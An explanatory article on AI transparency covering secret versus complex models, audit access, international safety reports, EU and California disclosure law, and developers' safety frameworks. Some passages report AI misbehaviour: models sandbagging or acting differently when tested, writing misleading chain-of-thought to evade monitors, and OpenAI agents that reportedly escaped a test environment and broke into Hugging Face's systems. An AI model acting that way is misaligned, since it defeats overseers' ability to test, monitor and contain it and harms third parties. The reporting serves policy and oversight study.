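# Transparency requirements for AI systems and the case against black-box models

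## What "black box" and "transparency" mean

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people can see how a developer built a system, test how it behaves and follow how it arrives at its answers. A system that lacks transparency is called a black box, because observers can see its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. Lenders, courts and hospitals use black boxes to help make decisions about credit, bail and treatment, and the large language models behind today's chatbots are also black boxes. In response, governments, safety researchers and consumer groups have demanded different kinds of transparency. Some critics want companies to publish more about their models, while others want outside inspectors to have access to the models, or want simple models to replace opaque ones. Some doubt that looking inside a system matters much if it demonstrably works.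 The dispute is partly about words, because both "black box" and "transparency" have more than one meaning.

### Secret formulas and formulas nobody can follow

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model may be a black box because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for any human to understand. Some models are black boxes for both reasons.

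American courts use a score called COMPAS in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its formula is a trade secret, but it is not especially complicated. Experts designed it from surveys rather than by machine learning, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published the formula.

The German credit agency SCHUFA has replaced a 
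secret scoring formula with a published one. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, and banks, landlords and phone companies consult its score. Basic Thinking (2022) reported that the agency had named the factors behind the score but kept the exact formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new score which, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*, uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 data attributes. Points for each criterion add up to a score between 100 and 999, so customers can now calculate it themselves. SCHUFA calls this the world's first completely transparent credit score. In an example from Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Neuer Schufa-Score*, an 18-year-old who opens a current account with an overdraft, gets a credit card and moves into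 a flat starts at 655 points, and with orderly conduct reaches 742 after one year and 789 after three.

Publication therefore reduces secrecy, with some reservations in this case. SCHUFA published a simpler replacement for its old formula, not the old formula itself, so part of the gain comes from the simplification. It also has other scores besides the published one. According to Deutschlandfunk's *BGH erleichtert Einklagen von Informationen bei Schufa* (2026), the old base score is to disappear only by the end of 2028. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, relays an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that found further models, including a separate score for mortgages.

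The new score has also drawn complaints. The German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) collected cases from its advice centres between March and May 2026, and *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (vzbv, 2026) quotes people who could not tell why their rating had dropped. One man with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts got 695 points. The federation chose striking cases and warns against inferring how common they are. The complaints still make sense, because the old formula is secret and nobody outside the agency can trace how the old rating became the new one. Customers who can add up their points may still wonder what the age of their credit card has to do with whether they pay their bills.

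### Weights, activations and gradients

Publishing a model helps much less when the model is a black box because of its complexity. Most current AI systems are neural networks, so publishing one means publishing a very large amount of simple arithmetic.

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, which multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. If a unit has the inputs 2 and 3 and the weights 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. This function leaves positive sums unchanged, so the unit's *activation* for that input is also 0.4. The activation changes with the input, while the weights stay the same. The activations of one layer of units are the inputs to the next. In a language model, the input is text split into words or pieces of words. The last layer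 produces a probability for every possible next piece, and the software uses these probabilities to draw one.

A *gradient* measures how much a result changes when one of the numbers behind it changes slightly. If the first weight in the example goes from 0.5 to 0.51, the activation goes from 0.4 to 0.42, so the gradient with respect to that weight is 2. During training, the software compares the network's output with the desired output, uses gradients to work out which direction to shift each weight to shrink the error, shifts all the weights a little, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Gradients exist for inputs as well as weights, and an attacker can use them to find which small change to a picture or a prompt would push the output furthest in the direction he wants.

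Anyone who has the weights and the code can therefore recompute what the network does with a given input, step by step, but still not understand it. A large model has billions of weights, which no programmer chose and which are not labeled with meanings. Rudin counts deep networks among the models that are too complicated to follow because they are highly recursive, applying functions to the results of other functions many layers deep.

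She cites a case from radiology. Zech and colleagues noticed that their neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest x-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which refers to the type of x-ray machine and not to the patient's lungs. The researchers had full access to the network, but none of its weights is labelled "portable", and outsiders would have received the same unlabelled numbers if the whole file had been published. Publishing a model's weights does not make it readable, though it does usefully allow outsiders to experiment on it.

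### Three things people call transparency

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) describes transparency as the most widely cited principle in AI ethics and notes that there is little agreement on what it means. In debates about AI, the word usually means one of three things. *Disclosure* is information about a system or its development that the developer gives to the public, a regulator or a customer. *Auditability* is how far an outsider can test the system and check the developer's claims. *Interpretability* is how well a person can follow the model's actual computation.

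Disclosure, auditability and interpretability can each occur without the others. A company that lets an auditor examine its system under a confidentiality agreement but publishes nothing has made the system auditable without disclosing it to the public. If Rudin is right about COMPAS, it is a formula that people could follow but are not allowed to see. A neural network with published weights is disclosed, and outsiders can test it, but they cannot follow how it produces its outputs.

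Different people need different kinds of transparency. Someone refused a loan wants to know what counted against her and how to contest it. Disclosure may be enough if the formula is as simple as SCHUFA's twelve criteria, but if it is a deep network, she needs some form of interpretability or a substitute for it. A chatbot user mostly wants to know whether to trust the answer. An auditor needs access to the system. A regulator needs disclosure too, though not necessarily public disclosure, and some way to check that it is true. The public depends on what developers publish, and mostly on the few people who read it critically. Smith and colleagues point out that transparency supports accountability only where such readers exist.

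For their own study, the researchers surveyed 400 people about generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 250 end-users, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers. Respondents rated the importance of 13 transparency features, from source citations to independent audits, and said whether the AI tool they used offered each one. The researchers define a feature's gap as its importance, on a scale from 0 to 100, minus the percentage of respondents who said it was available.

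Builders, end-users and policymakers largely agreed on what transparency is for. All three groups put accuracy and the protection of personal data first when asked what mattered most in using AI. Builders cared more than end-users about understanding how a system works, and policymakers cared more than either about knowing that AI had produced a text. End-users gave the highest ratings to citations and sources. Policymakers rated information on training data, reports on social impact and independent audits higher than the others did.

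The groups differed far more in what they thought they were getting. The average gap was about 35 points for end-users, 22 or 23 for policymakers and 17 to 19 for builders (the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures). Only 28% of end-users said that current practice reflects their needs very well, against 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Much of what developers publish goes into system cards, which describe how they trained and tested a model and what its limits are. 29% of end-users had heard of or used these cards, compared with 73% of builders. The largest gap for end-users, 55 points, was in indications of how confident the system is in an answer.

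People's needs also changed with the situation. When end-users asked a chatbot for a simple fact, 12% ranked a statement of the system's limits among the three most useful features, compared with 44% when they asked about a four-hour headache. Builders choosing a model for a product, rather than judging a single answer, turned towards audits, documentation and similar information about the system as a whole.

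Smith and colleagues think the gaps reflect power, because builders have the most say in which features exist. They may be right, but the survey measured what people believed was available, and builders may simply know where to look. The researchers suspect this for privacy information, which 80% of builders and 66% of end-users reported finding. The exact size of the gaps deserves little weight, because they were calculated by subtracting a percentage of yes-answers from a rating, and they leave out everyone who answered "don't know". On independent audits, that was 121 people, close to a third of the sample. The survey also did not cover auditors or people subject to decisions made by somebody else's model. For the latter, complaints like those about SCHUFA are a better guide.

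### What an outsider can get access to

Auditability depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box access from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" access.

| Access | What the outsider gets | An example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs, nothing more | Trying out prompts by hand to get a chatbot past its safeguards |
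| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model draws its next word | Rewording a prompt and watching whether a forbidden answer becomes more likely, even while the model still refuses |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Fine-tuning the model to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it does not normally show |
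| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, internal test results and other facts about development and deployment | Checking whether the questions of a test were already in the training data |

Black-, grey- and white-box access form a scale, and outside-the-box access is separate from it. An auditor can have all the documents without being able to query the model, or have all the weights without seeing the training data. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. For developers who fear leaks, they describe a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any procedure on the model, including fine-tuning, but not copy its weights.

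### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

An *interpretable model* is simple or constrained enough for a person to follow its actual computation. Rudin, who wants such models to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions, gives the example of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida crime data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. A judge can check the result in seconds and see what the rules leave out, such as how serious the current charge is. What counts as interpretable depends on the subject. A short list of rules suits a table of ages and convictions but not photographs, because a single pixel means nothing on its own.

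A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black box's output, produced afterwards by a separate method that leaves the model unchanged. Often the method trains a second, simpler model to imitate the first and presents the simpler model's rules as the reason for the output. The explanation's *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the original model computed.

An imitation that agrees with the original model in 90% of cases is unfaithful in the other 10%. It can also be unfaithful by giving the same answers for different reasons, which is harder to notice. Rudin again uses COMPAS as an example. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the COMPAS scores and, because their model used race, accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that uses race can come close to the scores of a model that does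 not. Rudin claims only that COMPAS may ignore race. Outsiders cannot check by reading the formula, because it is secret.

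## What the international assessments report about transparency

Scientists who advise governments on AI treat secrecy and complexity, the two things that can make a system a black box, as separate problems. They discuss these problems most fully in the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments started this series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England to establish a shared account of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to manage them. General-purpose AI means models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as large language models.

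The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and more than 100 experts took part. A panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. China nominated a member but the United States did not, although an official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel in 2024. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, but the writers had full discretion over the text.

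The second International AI Safety Report describes risks, practices and gaps in knowledge but makes no specific policy recommendations. A government that wants to use it to justify a duty to publish, or a duty to admit auditors, has to add its own view of how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the cost. The report comes close to a recommendation at one point, where it says that developers should not release a model's weights to the public without evaluating the risks. It covers only risks from the most advanced systems, whereas the first full edition, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy and copyright. It therefore offers little to someone trying to understand their credit score.

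Three other documents cover some of the same topics. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) is an interim version of the first edition, to which 75 experts contributed. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) set out research priorities for AI safety after a conference in Singapore with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. The United Nations (2026) describes the panel's 40 members as independent of any government, company or institution.

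None of the four documents requires anything of anyone.

| Document | Status | Main point on transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, interim report, May 2024 | Describes | Techniques for explaining a model's outputs are severely limited |
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Recommends research and leaves policy out | Auditors need better methods and secure facilities |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Describes | Nobody can reliably explain outputs, and developers know much that outsiders do not |
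| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | Describes, with a few recommendations in passing | Without independent assessment, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill |

The four documents agree on much, but they were not produced independently. Bengio chaired both the interim report and the 2026 edition, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sat on the planning committee for the *Singapore Consensus*, which built on the *International AI Safety Report*. Stephen Casper, lead author of the paper on auditors' access discussed above, helped write three of the four.

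### A gap in science and a gap in information

Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot yet trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. A model spreads what it has learned across many units, so it is hard to isolate the units responsible for any one behaviour. Interpretability methods, which try to explain these inner workings, rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

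In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust figures for how often a general-purpose AI model will complete a task correctly or how reliably it will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. This makes it harder to design safety tests and oversight, and to determine who is liable when a system causes harm.

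Bengio and colleagues find that testing a model from the outside does not reliably predict what it does in use, which makes opacity a more serious problem. They call the difference between test results and behavior in use the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Better tests may do more, but for now a good score is weak evidence of how a model will behave with the public.

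The second gap is in information. Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. Bengio and colleagues accept that a company can have legitimate reasons to keep its data secret, such as protecting intellectual property, staying ahead of competitors and keeping the model secure. Secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, but the result is harder to judge for an outsider who does not know what the developer filtered.

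Outsiders cannot get round this by building a copy, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they offer the public, so outside researchers often study weaker models than the developers do. Researchers who study how chatbots affect users also get little data on real conversations.

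Solving either problem would not solve the other. Bengio and colleagues point out that even if scientists learned to explain models, policymakers would still lack the facts that developers withhold. Publishing a network also does not make it understandable. BLOOM, a language model from the research project BigScience, is available with its weights, training data and code, subject to some restrictions on use, but nobody can reliably say why it produces one sentence rather than another.

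The gaps affect each other, because researchers need access to a model's internals to study them. Bengio and colleagues think that recent releases of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may help more researchers study highly capable systems. They put the best of these less than a year behind the best closed models. But a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and users can remove the safeguards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the same trade-off. The developer of a proprietary model has the most power to prevent misuse, though the panel considers even that insufficient at present, and outsiders have no control. Making the weights downloadable gives outsiders some control but removes almost all of the developer's power to prevent misuse. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities is therefore a risky way to give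 researchers access. As alternatives, Bengio and colleagues mention giving auditors full access before release or releasing the model to progressively larger groups.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide about AI before they have clear evidence on what it can do and what harm it may cause. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work or do damage, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". It is made worse because scientists cannot yet produce some of the evidence and developers hold some of what exists.

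Acting early risks producing rules that become outdated. Some existing rules attach duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

Transparency rules have an advantage here because they produce evidence. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosures, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues present these as ways to generate evidence faster, but add that it is too soon to know how useful they will be. This could support starting with disclosure while the evidence is thin and leaving stricter rules for later, though Bengio and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. The argument is weaker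 if the tests are poor predictors, because a law that makes developers publish the results would then mostly produce poor predictions.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also describes an evidence dilemma but defines it differently. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make them. This definition includes the risk of waiting but not the risk of acting too soon. UN News (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when he launched the panel's findings. His advice follows more easily from the panel's definition than from that of Bengio and colleagues, which includes the harm a hasty rule can do.

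### Interpretability as a safeguard

In May 2024, Bengio and the other contributors to the interim report called the techniques for explaining a model's outputs "severely limited". The 2026 edition gives much the same judgement. Both reports are expert summaries rather than measurements, so they cannot show how much the methods improved in the 21 months between them, but the contributors evidently did not think the problem was close to being solved.

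Bengio and colleagues give interpretability a modest place among the technical safeguards against harmful AI. One possible use is before release, when evaluators could examine a model's internal computations to find risks that ordinary tests miss, or to strengthen the case that the model is safe. In a proof of concept, researchers showed that tools for analysing a language model's internals could help evaluators identify harmful behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic began analysing the internals of its models for signs of "intent" and of situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues write that such methods are not common and that nobody has shown they can compete with other ways of evaluating a model.

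Some researchers hope to go further and prove mathematically that a model meets certain safety conditions. These proofs assume that test conditions match real use, and nobody can yet produce them for large models. Experts disagree considerably about how promising each approach is.

The other use is monitoring a model while it runs. A deployer can watch its internal computations or read its *chain of thought*, the text in which many current models work through a problem before they answer. Bengio and colleagues call watching the computations an efficient way to detect deception and reading the chain of thought an effective way to spot flaws in a model's reasoning, but they describe both as unreliable. If developers train a model to make its chain of thought look harmless, it can learn to write misleading reasoning instead.

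Nearly all state-of-the-art models go through adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to respond properly. Interpretability, by contrast, has seen little use in deployed systems. No developer could currently comply with a law that required proof of safety based on a model's internals.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is somewhat more hopeful. It describes interpretability as increasingly important in searching for hidden dangerous behaviour, and the chain of thought as promising if it is faithful and readable. The panel also mentions probes, small models that read a property from another model's activations, such as whether the model is being honest. This method exists, at least in an early form, but outsiders can assess a probe on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than a chat window.

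The panel also considers the people about whom AI systems make decisions, a group the 2026 safety report largely leaves aside. It finds that many systems used for such decisions are not transparent or explainable enough. When people cannot find out how a decision was made, it is harder to hold the developer or the organisation using the system to account, and harder for those people to get a remedy if the decision violated their rights. The panel lists transparency and accountability among the promising responses, but does not specify what an adequate explanation would contain. It warns that teaching the public about AI complements the developer's responsibility but cannot replace it. People also learn more easily about models designed to be legible.

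### What developers report and who checks it

Different ways of reducing the information gap reveal different facts. System cards usually contain the results of pre-release tests. Transparency reports cover a company's risk management more generally, and at least 20 developers have published one under a voluntary G7 scheme. Incident reports record harm that AI has caused, including harm after release, which pre-release tests cannot capture. Whistleblower protection helps bring out information that a company would rather not report at all. Bengio and colleagues explain the need for this protection by noting that much of AI development happens out of public view.

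The assessments find little evidence on how well these practices work. The reason is partly circular, because risk management would be judged by the incidents it prevents, and few people report incidents systematically. The EU, South Korea and California have made some of these practices law, but too recently for anyone to assess the effect in detail.

The most detailed voluntary documents are Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, in which companies describe how they plan to handle serious risks from their most advanced models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. In a typical framework, the company makes conditional promises, such as to tighten security and restrict what a model does if tests show that it could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders have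 no established way to validate that last decision before the model is released. The frameworks also rarely include numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

It is hard to tell whether companies keep these promises. Bengio and colleagues say outside assessments are scarce because most frameworks are new, little information is public, and there are no standardised external audits. They call auditing a growing field with numerous tools, but find no common standard for outsiders to check a company against its own framework. They also cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, which is a reason not to take a published framework as evidence of what a company does.

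The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess rigorously to a common standard. It describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", but the comparison suggests that AI should be assessed in a similar way. The panel does recommend that rules on incident reports take account of AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, so that people can establish who had control when one causes harm.

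A right to inspect would not be enough for most countries. According to the panel, even most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules, and the institutions that could assess models independently are "embryonic".

Auditors also need methods that produce consistent results. Song and colleagues point out that different evaluations of an AI system's values can produce very different results because of simple choices in experimental design. They want researchers to develop methods that different organisations can apply in the same way. They also want secure facilities where outside auditors can test a model thoroughly without anyone stealing it, and they want evaluators to keep their tests secure so that developers cannot tune models to pass them. The UN panel reports that evaluators increasingly keep test questions private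 because models may have memorised published answers during training. This means the public cannot inspect the questions behind a published score.

Song and colleagues expect developers to share some information out of self-interest. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards, because an accident hurts the whole industry. AI companies might do the same with the thresholds at which they consider a risk too high. The argument is weaker for training data, which companies keep secret partly for competitive advantage, according to Bengio and colleagues. It is also weaker for test results that would embarrass only the company that published them.

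## The case for making developers publish more

The most direct way to close the information gap between developers and outsiders is to make developers publish what they know. Without this information, outsiders cannot judge whether a model is safe enough, compare it with rival models, or contest the developer's claims. For example, a model's high score on a medical exam means little if the exam questions were in its training data, and often only the developer can check whether they were.

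Developers could also disclose more without a scientific breakthrough. Nobody can yet explain reliably how a large model arrives at an answer, but its developer can look up how much computing power it used, which data it licensed and which tests it ran. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 items of information. IBM got all 34 points for information on the resources behind its model, such as data and computing power, while Midjourney and Mistral got none. A gap that wide suggests that much of the secrecy is the companies' choice.

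California's legislature turned to disclosure after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025, and an analysis by the California State Assembly describes it as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. Brookings explains the idea as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. This approach helps with the evidence dilemma because a duty to publish does little damage if the risks turn out to be small.

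### What the law requires and who gets to see it

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market. Wan and colleagues, writing in late 2025, gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which breaches carry penalties. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Commission's *Article 53* has the text of the EU duties as of 27 July 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has an unofficial copy of SB 53.

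| Who receives it | EU AI Act, Article 53 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the content used for training, on an official template | A safety framework (large developers only). With each new model, its release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators |
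| The regulator | On request, documentation of how the developer trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found | Critical safety incidents. From large developers, regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Companies that build on the model | Documentation of what the model can and cannot do | No separate duty |

In the EU, regulators can get far more information about a model than the public can. The documentation available to them includes the computing power and time used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Companies that build the model into their own products learn its intended tasks, the uses the developer allows and its release date, among other details listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*. The public gets only the summary of the training content. Developers must also have a policy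 for complying with copyright law, but Article 53 does not require them to publish it.

Developers of open models, who publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence, do not have to give regulators or customers the documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The training summary and the copyright policy are still compulsory.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that signatories keep a safety framework, review it at least once a year and send each update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that signatories must describe how they have used a model, including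 in developing other models, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Wan and colleagues find that the Code can only encourage signatories to consider publishing the documentation. At the end of 2025, seven of the 13 companies they scored had signed in full and xAI had signed in part. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed.

SB 53 requires developers to publish more about safety than Article 53 does, but less about how they made the model. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require developers to publish their training data, computing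 power or energy use.

Developers' reports to California's Office of Emergency Services about incidents and internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, with the information anonymised and aggregated.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, at least in its rules for models that developers use internally. Charnock and colleagues note that frameworks under the Act must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and that developers must give the state confidential summaries of this risk every quarter. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

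The Hiroshima reporting framework, the G7's scheme for transparency reports, has no legal force, so a developer with something to hide can stay out.

### Why the Hugging Face breach reportedly fell outside SB 53

In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, write that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting, because SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents" and defines them narrowly. The law recognises four kinds:

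- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident.
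- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but only those that threaten damage on a catastrophic scale. Goyal and colleagues mention no deaths or injuries in the Hugging Face case. The remaining ground for reporting is deception, which is reportable even if nobody gets hurt. But Goyal and colleagues read the law as excluding what a model does during an evaluation, and the agents were in one.

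It is unclear whether a developer must report to the state when its agents break out of a test and into another company. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, so a test with another purpose would not qualify. But an agent can break out of a test without deceiving anyone, and the state would also have to establish that the episode showed an increased catastrophic risk. Whichever reading is right, the developer can reasonably argue that it owes no report. A definition that included near misses would close this gap, but it would also lead to more reports about minor events.

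### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, now in its third edition by Wan and colleagues, measures what companies make public about their flagship foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models). It has 34 indicators on the resources used to build the model, 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. Each is worth one point, with no partial credit.

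Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or add information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

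The indicator on capabilities shows how this works. In the 2023 and 2024 editions, a developer could earn the point with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, such as a sentence saying that its model can generate text, translate and write code. In 2025 the researchers wanted a list of the capabilities that the developer had specifically optimised for during post-training, the later stage in which it shapes a model for particular tasks and behaviour. Both scorers would give the same sentence a zero under this standard, because it does not say what the developer trained the model for. A company that published it in both 2024 and 2025 would therefore have lost a point without becoming any more secretive. Seven of the 13 companies met the new standard.

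IBM scored 95 out of 100 in 2025, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. But only nine of the 100 indicators were the same as before, while 55 were new and 36 were derived from old ones. Wan and colleagues name the new indicators as one possible cause of the fall but do not calculate how much they contributed.

The list of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index and averaged about 22 points, which pulled the mean down. For the eight companies where Wan and colleagues give a figure for the change since 2024, the average fell by only about six points, roughly a third of the headline drop. Even that smaller drop reflects both stricter indicators and real changes in what companies publish. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports, which may have lowered their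 scores, because a company can put new information in its report that researchers could not have found.

But some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta, whose score dropped from 60 to 31, released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72, so high scores were still possible under the stricter indicators.

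Companies publish least about what goes into a model and what happens after its release. On average they earned 15% of the points for the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, 25% for data on how people use the model, 26% for computing power and 29% for the model's impact. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of building their models.

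Developers are more forthcoming about test results, but outsiders can do little with them. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their model can do, but only two published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

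Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. Consumers are less able to use facts about training data when they choose a chatbot. The best argument for making disclosure compulsory is that the researchers do not expect the market to improve it on many of the weakest topics. They do expect the EU's training-data summary to raise scores in future editions.

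### Promises that change without notice

Publishing a safety framework lets outsiders hold a company to its promises, but only if they notice when the promises change. Zhu collected every publicly available version of twelve AI developers' frameworks, along with the developers' own changelogs and announcements about revisions, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what a commitment covers, who has to act, what triggers the duty, how strong the duty is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result.

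For eight of the pairs, the developer had published some account of the revision. Zhu asked of each material change whether someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. Of 392 changes, the accounts left out 118 entirely. Another 134 appeared only in general terms, as when a developer writes that it has made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive without naming the requirements. Counting both groups as silent gives the strict rate, and counting only the changes that the accounts left out gives the lenient one:

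strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerned AI that speeds up research. It originally referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and in the next version to acceleration from "historical rates". The company announced that it had sharpened its capability levels, but the new wording contains no number. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling external research and government access. The next version of its policy contained only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change.

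About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict count, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of improvements, so readers who rely on a developer's own summary will get too favourable a picture. The study does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall, because the 75% leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. New and strengthened commitments together number about 250, slightly more than the 230 that developers weakened, removed or moved. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since people who write changelogs may simply be most interested in what they have added.

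The 64% is less certain than the 30%. Claude models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only human coder. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had announced a change fully or only in general terms, the distinction that separates the strict rate from the lenient one. They agreed with Zhu much more closely on which changes the accounts had left out altogether. The strict rate also drops to 49% if one counts changed sections instead of changed commitments.

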